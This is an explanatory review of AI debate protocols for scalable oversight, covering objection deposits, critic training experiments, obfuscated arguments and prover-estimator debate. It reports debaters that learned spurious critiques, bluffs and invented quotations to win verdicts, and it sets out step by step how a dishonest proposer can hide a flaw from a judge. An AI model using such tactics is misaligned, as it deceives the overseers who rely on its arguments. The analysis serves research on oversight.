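A deposit that rises with each objection would suit AI debate for the same reason. Under the one-flaw rule, an honest critic often needs only one good objection. If the first objection requires a deposit of one unit, the second two and so on, a critic who makes twelve objections stakes 78 units in total, compared with one unit for a single objection. An AI debater's deposit would be part of its reward, so honest critics would not be excluded for lack of money.

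Deposits are harder to use in AI debate because the judge makes mistakes. Ethereum checks the last step of a dispute exactly, so a careful honest party can count on a refund. In an AI debate, an honest critic would sometimes lose the deposit for a true objection.

Suppose the debater with a 10% chance of winning now faces a penalty of half the value of a win for a failed objection. An objection that succeeds with probability p is then worth p − 0.5(1 − p), which is more than 0.1 only if p is above 40%. The penalty deters many bad objections, since without it the debater would try any objection with more than a 10% chance of success. But it selects objections by how persuasive they are. If a subtle but true objection persuades the judge 30% of the time and a forceful but false one does so 45% of the time, the debater will drop the true objection and keep the false one.

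The weak judge in the experiment by Wells and colleagues was in roughly this position. A deposit would have done little to discourage the harsh critiques, because they were winning. The penalty for spurious objections has the same weakness if it relies on the judge who was fooled. The penalty would work better if the proposer's evidence were easy to check, such as a program that runs correctly on the input the critic said would break it.

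A refund also doesn't give the proposer more room to reply. *BoLD* warns that an attacker could file so many false reports that Ethereum cannot process all the honest replies in time, even if the attacker eventually pays for those replies. In an AI debate, the judge's attention is limited, so a charge for objecting helps only if it reduces the number of objections that reach the judge.

BoLD has also had trouble determining who deserves a refund. In its multi-stage version, a false claim can sometimes help the correct report win, and the record of the dispute doesn't always show which of the smaller claims were honest. Arbitrum has to identify them using information from outside the record. A debate judge may likewise pick the right winner because of a bad objection, so refunding every objection on the winning side would reward some bad ones.

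No published experiment appears to have penalized language models for raising objections in debate training. This would be easy to test with mathematics problems, where researchers could use an answer key to count how many true objections each size of penalty suppresses.

### Whether the critic needs to be trained

The simplest remedy might be to leave the critic as it is, because a critic that never trains on verdicts cannot learn spurious critiques from them. Arcadia Alignment tested whether this has any downside.

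The researchers imitated training by choosing among many samples. For each question, the debating model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longer version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the proposer's probability of winning after each exchange. To imitate a trained critic, the researchers picked the critique out of ten that gave the proposer the lowest probability of winning. They chose the proposer's solutions by the same method, but in the proposer's favor. This let them strengthen each side separately and see how the proposer's accuracy changed.

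Without a critic, choosing solutions that the judge liked made the proposer less accurate on programming problems, even as its chance of winning rose. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Strengthening the critic made almost no difference on programming, grid puzzles or formal proofs, and strengthening the rebuttals didn't help either. Debate did better than giving the proposer more room to think on programming and grid puzzles, but worse on formal proofs.

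The group calls the result inconclusive. The main test used only 28 questions, because each one required about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500. The uncertainty also grew as the critic became stronger, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. A trained critic might become useful only once the proposer has learned to get past an untrained one, and the proposer may not have reached that point.

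The method can't show whether training would make the critic worse, either. Choosing the best of ten critiques finds only behaviour that the model already shows fairly often. Wells and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can gradually strengthen behaviour that was almost absent at first, and a habit of denouncing every solution could easily grow this way. Arcadia Alignment also can't study habits that carry over from one question to the next, because it chooses separately for each question.

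A penalty for each failed objection would fall heavily on some honest critics who turn out to be right. To save money, the researchers turned off the critic's private reasoning. The critic then often announced several flaws, withdrew them one by one and only afterwards found a real error. By then the judge had become suspicious. Letting critics think in private before they object would avoid much of the problem.

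### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues removed the incentive to attack by letting their critic agree and not training it on the verdicts. The updated post adds competition mathematics to the coding and logic problems in their original paper, for a total of eight combinations of models and subjects.

The judge's score is its macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly even if most solutions are correct. In each pair of models, the first number refers to the debater and the second to the judge.

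| Subject | Models | Solution only | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
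| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues count five successes out of eight, but they compare full debate with letting the proposer keep defending its own solution, which sometimes misled the judge. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, debate did clearly better in four of those five cases. In the fifth, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well without debate.

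Elasky and colleagues argue that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and only if the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it. When the weakest judges did try to check, they made elementary arithmetic mistakes.

Even the better judges relied heavily on the critic. For the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this gap probably arises because critics go wrong on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often just endorsed the critic's opinion, despite instructions to verify the solution independently. This does little harm while the critic is honest, but after the kind of training that Wells and colleagues used, the same judge could be very easy to mislead.

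A commenter objected that letting the critic agree makes this a more elaborate grading system, not a test of adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates are not adversarial. They plan to train models under a reward that gives the critic a reason to agree with correct solutions. If the debaters disagree, one gains and the other loses, as in ordinary debate. If they agree, both lose when they are wrong and earn nothing otherwise. A critic facing a correct solution could then avoid a loss by agreeing, but it would still have a reason to attack if it expected to fool the judge more than half the time. On tasks without an answer key, someone would still have to find out when both debaters were wrong.

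## Flaws that neither debater can locate

Most of the rules described so far reward a critic who can point to a specific error. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that an honest critic often can't do this, because a dishonest proposer can make an obfuscated argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate.

Researchers already knew that debate could fail in theory if the best move takes too much computation to find. The new finding was that people arguing in ordinary language could often create this situation, and that the result looked much like honest argument. Recursion then fails because the critic must choose a branch each round and has no reason to prefer any of them.

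### A false claim split ten times

Barnes and Christiano use simple logic to show how a proposer can hide an error without knowing where it is. X ⇒ Y means "if X, then Y", and is false only when X is true and Y is false. The proposer defends a false claim F by picking a statement A that both debaters think has an even chance of being true, then claiming both A and A ⇒ F.

Together these two claims prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the false claim is A ⇒ F, and if A is false, it is A. The debaters don't know whether A is true, so they don't know which claim to dispute.

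The proposer can split any disputed claim X in a similar way, by picking another even-chance statement B and claiming B ⇒ X and (B ⇒ X) ⇒ X. If X is true, so are both new claims. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. After two rounds of splitting, with B used to defend A and a further statement C used to defend A ⇒ F, there are four final claims:

| If | the only false final claim is |
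|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false and B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true and C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Each of the four claims has a 1 in 4 chance of being the false one. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 final claims, and a critic choosing at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one. The proposer doesn't have to write out all of them, because a recursive debate follows a single path and so needs only ten even-chance statements.

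A judge would probably be suspicious of an argument built from unrelated statements, so Barnes and Christiano give a method for building one from relevant subclaims in ordinary language. The proposer picks a subclaim that is probably true if the proposer's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say. The proposer argues that it is true and that it supports the answer, then defends it by the same method. After many repetitions, the proposer either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make a false conclusion easy to defend.

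### The factors of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Mathematicians can still prove that it isn't prime, because a primality test doesn't have to find the factors.

Suppose the debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test, T, which shows that it does. To prove that T is reliable, the debater claims that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies T is always right when it reports that a number isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims there is no prime factor below X and none above it.

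The example needs a small correction because one factor of RSA-2048 lies below its square root and the other above, so the critic can always find a false claim by comparing X with the square root. The dishonest debater should instead split only the range up to the square root, which contains just one factor, and choose X so that the factor is equally likely to be on either side.

Both debaters then know that one of the claims is false, but not which one. The number's square root is about 2¹⁰²⁴, so a critic who could always pick the right half would find the factor in about 1,024 rounds. Picking the right half in every round is therefore as hard as factoring the number.

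The honest critic can say only that one of the two claims must be wrong, because the primality test is right. The dishonest debater can reply that one of the two steps in the proof about T must be wrong.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat a judge. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof about T is much easier than factoring a huge number. Failing to find an error in the proof is therefore good evidence that there isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor means little. In other subjects, the judge may have no such clue. Mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

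### What the judge sees

The judge has to tell apart two debates that look almost the same:

| | Sound argument, dishonest critic | Obfuscated argument, honest critic |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's position | An error is unlikely enough to trust the argument | The same |
| Critic's position | There is probably an error somewhere, but I can't say where | The same |
| Any step the judge checks | Always correct | Almost always correct |

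Random checks are unlikely to find one false claim among 1,024, and choosing which claims to check more cleverly doesn't help much. The lower bound that Li and colleagues proved implies that a judge needs at least 820 human judgments to be right 90% of the time about an argument of this shape, even if the judge can see the whole argument and has an honest critic's help.

A rule that counts only specific objections favours the dishonest proposer, because the honest critic has only an unfocused doubt to offer. A penalty for failed objections makes this worse. If the penalty is half the value of a win, an honest critic who objects to one of the 1,024 claims at random should expect to lose almost the full penalty.

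Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem either. It catches a debater whose answers change, but this proposer can commit to every detail in advance because it doesn't know which detail is false.

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest critic could start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. This would work if the critic could explain why the argument looks suspicious. But a physicist who has solved many similar problems may only be able to say that this approach feels messy and another feels cleaner. A judge without that experience can't check the feeling, and a dishonest critic could claim to have it too.

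### Icebergs, trains and a ball on a string

As far as they could tell, Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including those about the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They drew each argument as a tree of questions, in which the answers on one level were supposed to imply the answer above. At the early branches, they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake. There seemed to be no easy way to find it without examining every question.

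The honest arguments were also long. One tree had about 30 questions when Barnes and Christiano had expanded less than half of it. The two sides barely disagreed about the final claims, and the largest gap was about 100% against 96%.

Small doubts like these add up. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 30 independent claims are all true. A critic who gives each claim a 96% chance of being true gives the conclusion only a 29% chance, since 0.96³⁰ ≈ 0.29. The critic can reject the conclusion while calling every claim very likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. Even a judge who was 99% sure of each of the 30 claims would be only 74% sure of the conclusion.

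Another honest argument, about three icebergs, had more than 20 questions but had reached a final claim in only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular question. To avoid losing there, the debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

These examples show that people can use the tactic, but not how often it would succeed. The team did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. With more practice, the honest debaters might also have found shorter or stronger arguments. The tactic also appeared in free-text debates, where its value was less clear because dishonest debaters could already use ambiguity or change the subject.

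### Which arguments a judge can still trust

Barnes and Christiano concluded that, when debaters have limited computing power, a judge may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. A random search can find them if the argument is short, or if it is long but robust, so that its conclusion is wrong only if many steps are. For example, suppose a conclusion based on 1,000 steps can be false only if at least 200 of them are. If it is false, a judge who checks 14 steps at random has about a 95% chance of finding an error.

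They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. An expert can have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that would make a layperson equally confident. The expert's reasoning is short because it relies on concepts that the expert may trust from long experience. If a model has learned similar shortcuts from data, it may detect that an answer is wrong but be no better than anyone else at searching the layperson's version of the argument for the flaw.

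Li and colleagues describe the same gap in terms of computation. Finding the flawed subclaim may take far more work than creating the subclaims.

Barnes and Christiano thought researchers could look either for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or for reasons to trust what models learn from data without verifying each answer through debate.

### Writing out the whole argument

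Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras took the first route in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The proposer writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, instead of using recursion, and the judge checks only the step that the critic disputes.

The proposer can't hide an error here, because the critic can go through every step. If both debaters can predict how a person would judge each step, as the theory assumes, the honest side can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The method is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

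The protocol also allows for questions on which people disagree. In one example, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out any with a clear methodological flaw. The proposer predicts that three quarters of people would see such a flaw in one study. If the critic disputes this, the judge asks human raters, and the proposer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

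In this version, the honest side is guaranteed to win at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that figure. The number of human judgments is still fixed, but it is very large under the paper's formula. Settling one disputed step requires about 20 million samples, even when errors in individual judgments barely affect the result. A single judgment is enough when people always give the same answer to the same question.

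This approach requires less human judgment, but the debaters have to produce and read the whole argument. In the code-review example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. With recursion, the proposer explains only the parts that the reviewer disputes.

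*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the paper, explains why this loss could be serious. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps that it understands but people don't, and each step takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full explanation would have a million steps. In a recursive debate, the proposer would write the 1,000 original steps and then explain only the one the critic disputes, for a total of 2,000 steps.

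This saving depends on the critic knowing which step to dispute. If one of the 1,000 steps is wrong and neither debater knows which, the critic may have to expand them all, which brings the total back to a million. To guarantee that the honest side can win, doubly-efficient debate has to require the million steps from the start. If a model has learned a quick shortcut from a huge amount of data, the human version may be too long to write.

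### Planting a problem with a known answer

The same post explores a way to keep recursion. A critic that can't find the error may still be able to show that the proposer doesn't know the answers it claims to know.

In the RSA example, suppose the proposer divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and says that none contains a factor. The critic multiplies two primes and asks a copy of the proposer that hasn't seen the debate whether the product has a factor in a certain range. The critic can check the answer because it chose the primes. If the copy says there is no factor when there is one, the critic has a specific false claim to show the judge.

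This works only if the critic can create a problem with a known answer that the proposer can't distinguish from the real ones, which isn't always possible. For example, it is very hard to find an input that produces a given output of a cryptographic hash function. If the task is to find an input for a random-looking output, the critic can choose an input and compute its output, but if the task fixes the output in advance, the critic can't plant an answer without solving the problem.

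A reader of the post pointed out that a copy could also answer "I don't know". That answer would be evidence against the proposer only if the planted problem were about as hard as the original, and the researchers had not found a useful way to define similar difficulty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later turned to a different remedy, in which the critic states its doubts as probabilities.

### The search for obfuscation in language models

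No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to show language models winning debates with obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think debaters are likely to drift towards obfuscation in some settings, but their evidence comes from the human debates, where it emerged.

Besides the bluffs and invented quotations, the models that Kenton and colleagues trained learned other tricks. Critics complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and proposers relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Kenton and colleagues do not report any arguments in which a critic detected an error but couldn't locate it. The spurious critiques that Wells and colleagues observed were also a different problem, since those critics were attacking correct solutions.

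These experiments were unlikely to reveal obfuscation even if the models could produce it. The solutions to competition problems are short enough for the critic to check every line or solve the problem again. The debates also had no recursion, so a critic never had to choose one branch of a large argument.

A result from Kenton and colleagues may be weak early evidence of this problem. The critic they trained with the answer key could detect incorrect solutions but struggled to convince the judge. They suspect the judge was the cause, but the critic may often have detected that a solution was wrong without being able to locate the error. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by asking the critic to mark the first wrong line and comparing its accuracy on that task with its accuracy at rejecting whole solutions.

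Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, and lists a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments among the things still needed. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute asks researchers to build a set of debate questions on which a dishonest system could succeed with obfuscated arguments. They could then test whether a new rule stops obfuscation without also rejecting sound arguments of the same length.

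## Prover-estimator debate: doubts stated as probabilities

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a way for a critic that can't locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument to state its doubt as probabilities. The proposer, now called the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the critic, now called the estimator, assigns a probability that each subclaim is true.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't easily say where, and the programmer may not know either. A reviewer acting as estimator can express this doubt without finding a bug. If the function has 28 blocks of code, the reviewer could give each block a 90% chance of being correct and the whole function a 5% chance. These estimates are consistent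 if bugs in different blocks are independent, since 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05.

### How a debate runs

The debate starts with the prover answering a yes-or-no question and the estimator giving a probability that the correct answer is yes. A program then randomly draws yes with that probability and no otherwise, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, in this step and every later one.

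The rounds count down from d to 0. Each begins with a current claim and the estimator's probability for it, p. In round k, as long as k is above 0, the debaters do the following:

1. The prover calls p too low (1), about right (0) or too high (−1).
2. The prover breaks the claim into q subclaims. Everyone has agreed beforehand on a rule for combining them, such as that all of them must be true.
3. The estimator gives a probability for the first subclaim, then for the second given the answer to the first, and so on.
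4. A program uses these probabilities to draw an answer for every subclaim and applies the combining rule. The outcome is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false.
5. The prover receives r^k × call × (outcome − p).
6. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim of the next round.

The number r is fixed and below 1, so the rewards grow as k decreases. Brown-Cohen and Irving count the rounds upwards instead in their post, so their r is above 2.

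In round 0, the judge's verdict replaces the random draw. The reward is call × (verdict − p), because r⁰ = 1. As in cross-examination, a copy of the prover that has not seen the debate provides the facts for the judge to check.

The judge therefore rules on one small claim per debate. In the earlier rounds, the rewards depend only on how the estimator's probabilities compare with one another. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a 20% chance and the prover called this too low. The prover expects to gain 0.5 × r^k if the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply a 70% chance, and to lose 0.1 × r^k if they imply 10%.

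### One error among ten subclaims

Suppose the prover's answer is false and both debaters know it. The prover supports the answer with ten subclaims that must all be true for the argument to work. Nine are true and one is false, but neither debater has any idea which. In an ordinary recursive debate, a critic would have to dispute one of the ten and would pick a true one nine times in ten.

The estimator can instead give each subclaim a probability of 0.9. To keep the example short, suppose the judge checks whichever subclaim the prover picks. A prover who calls the estimate too low gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Its expected reward is

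0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Calling the estimate too high reverses the signs, so the prover again expects nothing. Calling it about right earns nothing for certain.

The estimator would lose by giving careless estimates. If it gave each subclaim 0.5, the prover could call any of them too low and gain 0.4 on average. If it gave each subclaim 1, the prover could call one too high and gain 1 if it happened to pick the false subclaim and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.1.

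Splitting the claims further doesn't help the prover. If each subclaim rests on ten steps, the false step is one of 100, and the estimator can give each step a probability of 0.99. In the earlier argument with 1,024 final claims, an estimator who gives each claim a probability of 1,023/1,024 loses nothing on average.

### Making the doubts add up

Giving every subclaim a probability of 0.9 is not quite enough, because the estimates must also be consistent with the estimator's probability for the whole answer, which is 0 because the estimator knows the answer is false. If ten subclaims are independent and each is 90% likely, there is a 35% chance that all of them are true. A prover who said that 0 was too low would then expect to gain 0.35 × r^k.

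The estimator avoids this by letting each probability depend on the earlier answers. It gives the first subclaim 9/10. If the first is true, the error must be in one of the other nine, so the second gets 8/9. If the first two are true, the third gets 7/8. The ninth gets 1/2, and if all nine are true, the tenth must be false and gets 0. The chance that all ten are true is

9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × … × 1/2 × 0 = 0

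Once one subclaim turns out false, the estimator gives all the later ones a probability of 1, because there is only one error. The overall probability of each subclaim is still 0.9. For example, the second subclaim's probability is 9/10 × 8/9 + 1/10 × 1 = 0.9.

The next round has to use this overall probability. The estimate of 0 for the tenth subclaim applies only if the first nine are true, but overall it is true nine times in ten. A prover who could challenge the 0 would call it too low and gain 0.9 on average, even though the estimator had made no mistake.

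### What the estimator has to know

The estimator doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, as long as the prover can't tell the estimator's estimates from the truth. The accuracy required of the estimates therefore depends on how well the prover can tell the difference.

Suppose one of the ten subclaims rests on a long calculation and is the false one in 40% of arguments of this type. If the prover has noticed this pattern, it can pick that subclaim, call the estimate of 0.9 too high, and gain 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 on average. The estimator should then give this subclaim 0.6 and each of the others about 0.93. An estimate of 0.9 for every subclaim is good enough if the prover has no way of noticing the pattern.

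This standard comes from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), which defines when predictions are good enough to stand in for real outcomes. A weather forecaster meets it if no test in an agreed class can tell the real weather from weather drawn at random using the forecast probabilities. If the class contains every efficient test, even a sceptical scientist could not refute the forecasts by observation alone.

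In prover-estimator debate, the tests are those the prover could run with a little extra computation. A test takes the subclaims, the estimates and a set of answers, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Its average over many questions must change by less than a small amount, δ, when the true answers are replaced with answers drawn at random from the estimates. The prover's choice of a subclaim and a call amounts to such a test, so if it earned more than δ on average, it would distinguish the estimates from the truth.

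Brown-Cohen and Irving write that a lying prover's calls are no better than a coin flip, which is true of their average reward but not of how often they are right. In the ten-subclaim example, "too low" is right nine times in ten, but its average reward is zero because a wrong call loses nine times what a right call gains.

If the prover knows that the fourth subclaim is the false one and the estimator doesn't, the prover can pick that subclaim, call 0.9 too high and gain 0.9 from an error in its own argument. Irving, replying to a comment on the post, says the result requires the estimator to know what the prover knows. Two copies of one model would roughly meet this condition if the estimator could also read the prover's reasoning or context. A stronger prover could steer an argument in ways the estimator can't defend against.

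### Building the estimates by repeated correction

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can meet this standard with a limited amount of computation. In their proof, they build the estimator by repeatedly correcting it. With ten subclaims, it starts by treating all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of true and false as equally likely, so each subclaim has a probability of 0.5.

The procedure next looks for a test that distinguishes these estimates from the truth by at least δ. One obvious test here is to call every subclaim's estimate too low, which gains 0.4 on average. The procedure then raises the probability of the combinations that the test favours, lowers the others, and adjusts the results to the nearest valid set of probabilities. It repeats this with a new test each time until no test reaches δ.

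This procedure is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for improving predictions when the measure of error can change at every step. The method guarantees that the average error falls towards zero as the number of steps grows. But the procedure makes a correction only when a test exposes an error of at least δ, so the corrections must stop after a number of steps at most proportional to 2^q/δ².

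The finished estimator makes the same list of corrections for each new question. The tests come from the prover's strategy, so the estimator in effect asks the prover many times how it would attack each set of estimates.

Nobody could carry out this construction, however, because choosing each correction requires the true answers to the subclaims, which may take exponential computation to find. The proof shows that a fairly efficient estimator exists, but developers would have to rely on ordinary training to find one that behaves similarly.

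### Stability

A dishonest estimator can also spread its doubt thinly across subclaims. Suppose the prover's answer is correct and rests on ten true subclaims that must all hold. The estimator can declare the answer certainly false, then give the subclaims the same ten probabilities as before. These estimates are consistent with one another, and when the judge confirms a subclaim, the prover gains only 0.1 because the estimate for that subclaim was only slightly wrong.

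Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by requiring honest arguments to be stable. Take the correct answers to the subclaims, and consider any set of estimates that gives each subclaim at most a probability ε of having the wrong answer. The doubts may be independent or linked in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε above 0,

probability that the conclusion comes out wrong ≤ ρ × ε

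A small ρ means that small errors about the subclaims can't affect the conclusion much. If ten true subclaims must all hold, ρ is 10, because a 10% doubt about each is enough to make the conclusion certainly false. If the conclusion needs only a majority of the ten, at least five must be false to overturn it. The estimator can overturn it with the least doubt about each subclaim by picking five at random to be false. Each subclaim is then false half the time, so ρ is 2.

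This ρ also appears in the protocol of Li and colleagues, where 1/ρ is the critic's guaranteed chance of drawing a false subclaim when the prover is lying. Here, 1/ρ is the smallest doubt about each subclaim that lets an estimator completely overturn a true conclusion. A larger ρ therefore makes errors harder to find and allows smaller doubts to overturn a true conclusion.

The first version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper used a stricter definition, which required the error in the conclusion to be smaller than the largest error in the subclaims. It also capped r at 1/4. A later revision allows the error to grow by a factor of ρ from the subclaims to the conclusion, and sets r to 1/ρ.

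### Why later rounds carry larger rewards

With r = 1/ρ, each round's reward is ρ times the previous round's. This cancels what a dishonest estimator would gain by spreading its doubt over more and more steps.

Suppose the prover's answer is true, the estimator gives it a 20% chance, and the prover calls this too low. The debate has two rounds of splitting before the judge's check, and each claim depends on a majority of ten subclaims, all of them true, so ρ is 2 and r is 1/2. To defend its 20%, the estimator needs the conclusion to come out false 80% of the time. Because of stability, it must give at least one subclaim a probability of at most 60%, and the prover picks that subclaim. To defend the 60%, the estimator must give at least one of that subclaim's own ten subclaims a probability of at most 80%.

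The estimator can give up the lie at any stage by switching to accurate estimates:

| Where the truth comes out | Estimate it contradicts | Error | Weight of the round | Prover's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First split (round 2) | 20% | 0.8 | 1/4 | 0.2 |
| Second split (round 1) | 60% | 0.4 | 1/2 | 0.2 |
| Judge's check (round 0) | 80% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

If every round had the same weight, the estimator would delay the truth as long as possible, because the error shrinks each time. With growing weights, delay doesn't reduce its loss. The estimator also loses an average opening reward of 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.025, so its total loss from lying is 0.225. If it had rated the answer as true from the start, it would have lost only the opening reward of 1/8, or 0.125.

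Telling a bigger lie halfway through doesn't help the estimator either. It could choose subclaim probabilities that imply a 0% chance instead of 20%. The prover would lose 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05 in that round, but at least one subclaim estimate would be off by 0.5. The prover would gain 0.25 by exposing that error in the next round, so its net gain would still be 0.2.

The same reasoning works for any number of rounds. Let e_k be the error in the estimate that the prover challenges in round k. Since the prover always picks the subclaim with the largest error, stability guarantees it an expected reward in each splitting round of at least

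r^k × (e_k − ρ × e_(k−1)) = r^k × e_k − r^(k−1) × e_(k−1)

The two sides are equal because r × ρ = 1. In the sum of the rewards, the second term of each round cancels the first term of the next, and the judge's check supplies the last e_0. This leaves r^d × e_d plus an opening reward of r^(d+1) × (1 − e_d). The total is at least r^(d+1), which is what the prover gets from an estimator who is honest throughout.

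If all ten subclaims had to be true and r were still 1/2, the estimator could shrink its error from 0.8 to 0.08 and then to 0.008. Its total penalty for lying would be about 0.033, much less than the 0.125 penalty for honesty. Setting r to 1/10 would remove this incentive to lie but cut the honest prover's guaranteed reward from 1/8 to 1/1,000.

### What happens to flooding and vague doubt

The estimator can doubt as many steps as it likes without increasing its penalty. Faced with a sound 12-step proof, it could give every step a 10% chance of being wrong, which implies a 72% chance that the proof fails if the doubts are independent. The prover can send only one step to the judge, and when the judge confirms that step, the estimator loses 0.1, the same as if it had doubted only that step.

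Stability limits the damage. With ρ = 2, doubts of 10% can't lower the probability of a true conclusion by more than 20 percentage points, whether there are twelve of them or a hundred, because the limit depends only on the largest doubt. To exceed that limit, the estimator has to increase at least one doubt above 10%, and the prover can pick that one.

Prover-estimator debate allows unfocused doubt, but the estimator has to commit to it by stating probabilities. If it claims that a proof must be wrong somewhere, it has to give a probability that the whole proof is correct, then consistent probabilities for its steps. The prover can challenge any of these probabilities. The estimator no longer has to guess at a specific error for its doubt to count, and it can't doubt the whole proof while conceding each step, at least when the argument is stable.

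The estimator also can't sway the judge with emotional language the way the critics that Wells and colleagues trained did, because it gives only probabilities and a program does most of the scoring. The prover still writes the subclaims, so it could word the last one misleadingly.

### What the theorems guarantee

One half of the main theorem, completeness, covers an honest prover. It requires that the prover's arguments be stable and that the prover be able to answer every subclaim in them correctly. If each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, the honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions. The estimator can't prevent this, however much computing power it has.

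Soundness covers every prover, honest or not. For any strategy the prover adopts, there is an estimator of limited size that holds the prover's average reward to at most

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is as small as the designers choose. The first term comes from the opening reward. The second covers what the prover can earn in later rounds, where each reward compares an old estimate with new ones. Because both are within δ of being indistinguishable from the truth, the prover gains less than 2δ per round.

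Soundness doesn't depend on stability. If a prover has the right answer but no stable argument for it, its reward may be too low, but it can't raise that reward by lying. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as necessary for the method to be useful but not for it to be safe.

In the example with ρ = 2 and two rounds of splitting, an honest prover's expected reward is at least 0.125, while that of a prover that is right half the time is at most 0.0625 + η. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could use this gap to tell whether training had worked, even without an answer key. An average reward near 0.125 would mean that the prover was nearly always right, and a much lower average would mean that something had failed. This test depends on a well-trained estimator, because a lying prover could get a higher reward against a weak estimator.

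The two halves together determine how the prover should play. If the prover commits to the strategy that does best against the estimator's best reply, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader. In every such equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. The first version of the paper gave a bound of 1 − 4ε.

With ε = 0.01, the prover is right more than 95% of the time, but the conditions for this result are demanding. The prover's arguments must be stable on at least 99.875% of questions, and it must know the answers to their subclaims at least that often. Its average reward must also be within 0.00125 of the best it could get.

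Li and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this guarantee. It holds on average over many questions, so the remaining 5% of errors could all fall on one rare type of question. It also requires the estimator to find a good reply to whatever the prover does, and that reply can depend on the prover's strategy in complicated ways. In their own protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, which they expect to make training much easier. Their protocol covers the same class of stable problems and doesn't need probability estimates.

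### What the estimator's part costs

An honest prover has little extra work to do, but the estimator may need a great deal of computation. In the revised theorem, the size of the estimator's strategy grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where n is the length of the question in bits. Each unit is a simple operation or a call to the prover's own strategy. The first version of the paper had 2^(2q) in place of 2^(3q). For ten subclaims, 2^(2q) is about a million and 2^(3q) about a billion.

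The number of subclaims matters so much because the proof has the estimator keep a probability for every combination of true and false answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small constant. The number of rounds, d, appears only as a square, but as rounds are added, η has to shrink along with the honest prover's reward. The equilibrium result requires η to be ε/ρ^(d+1).

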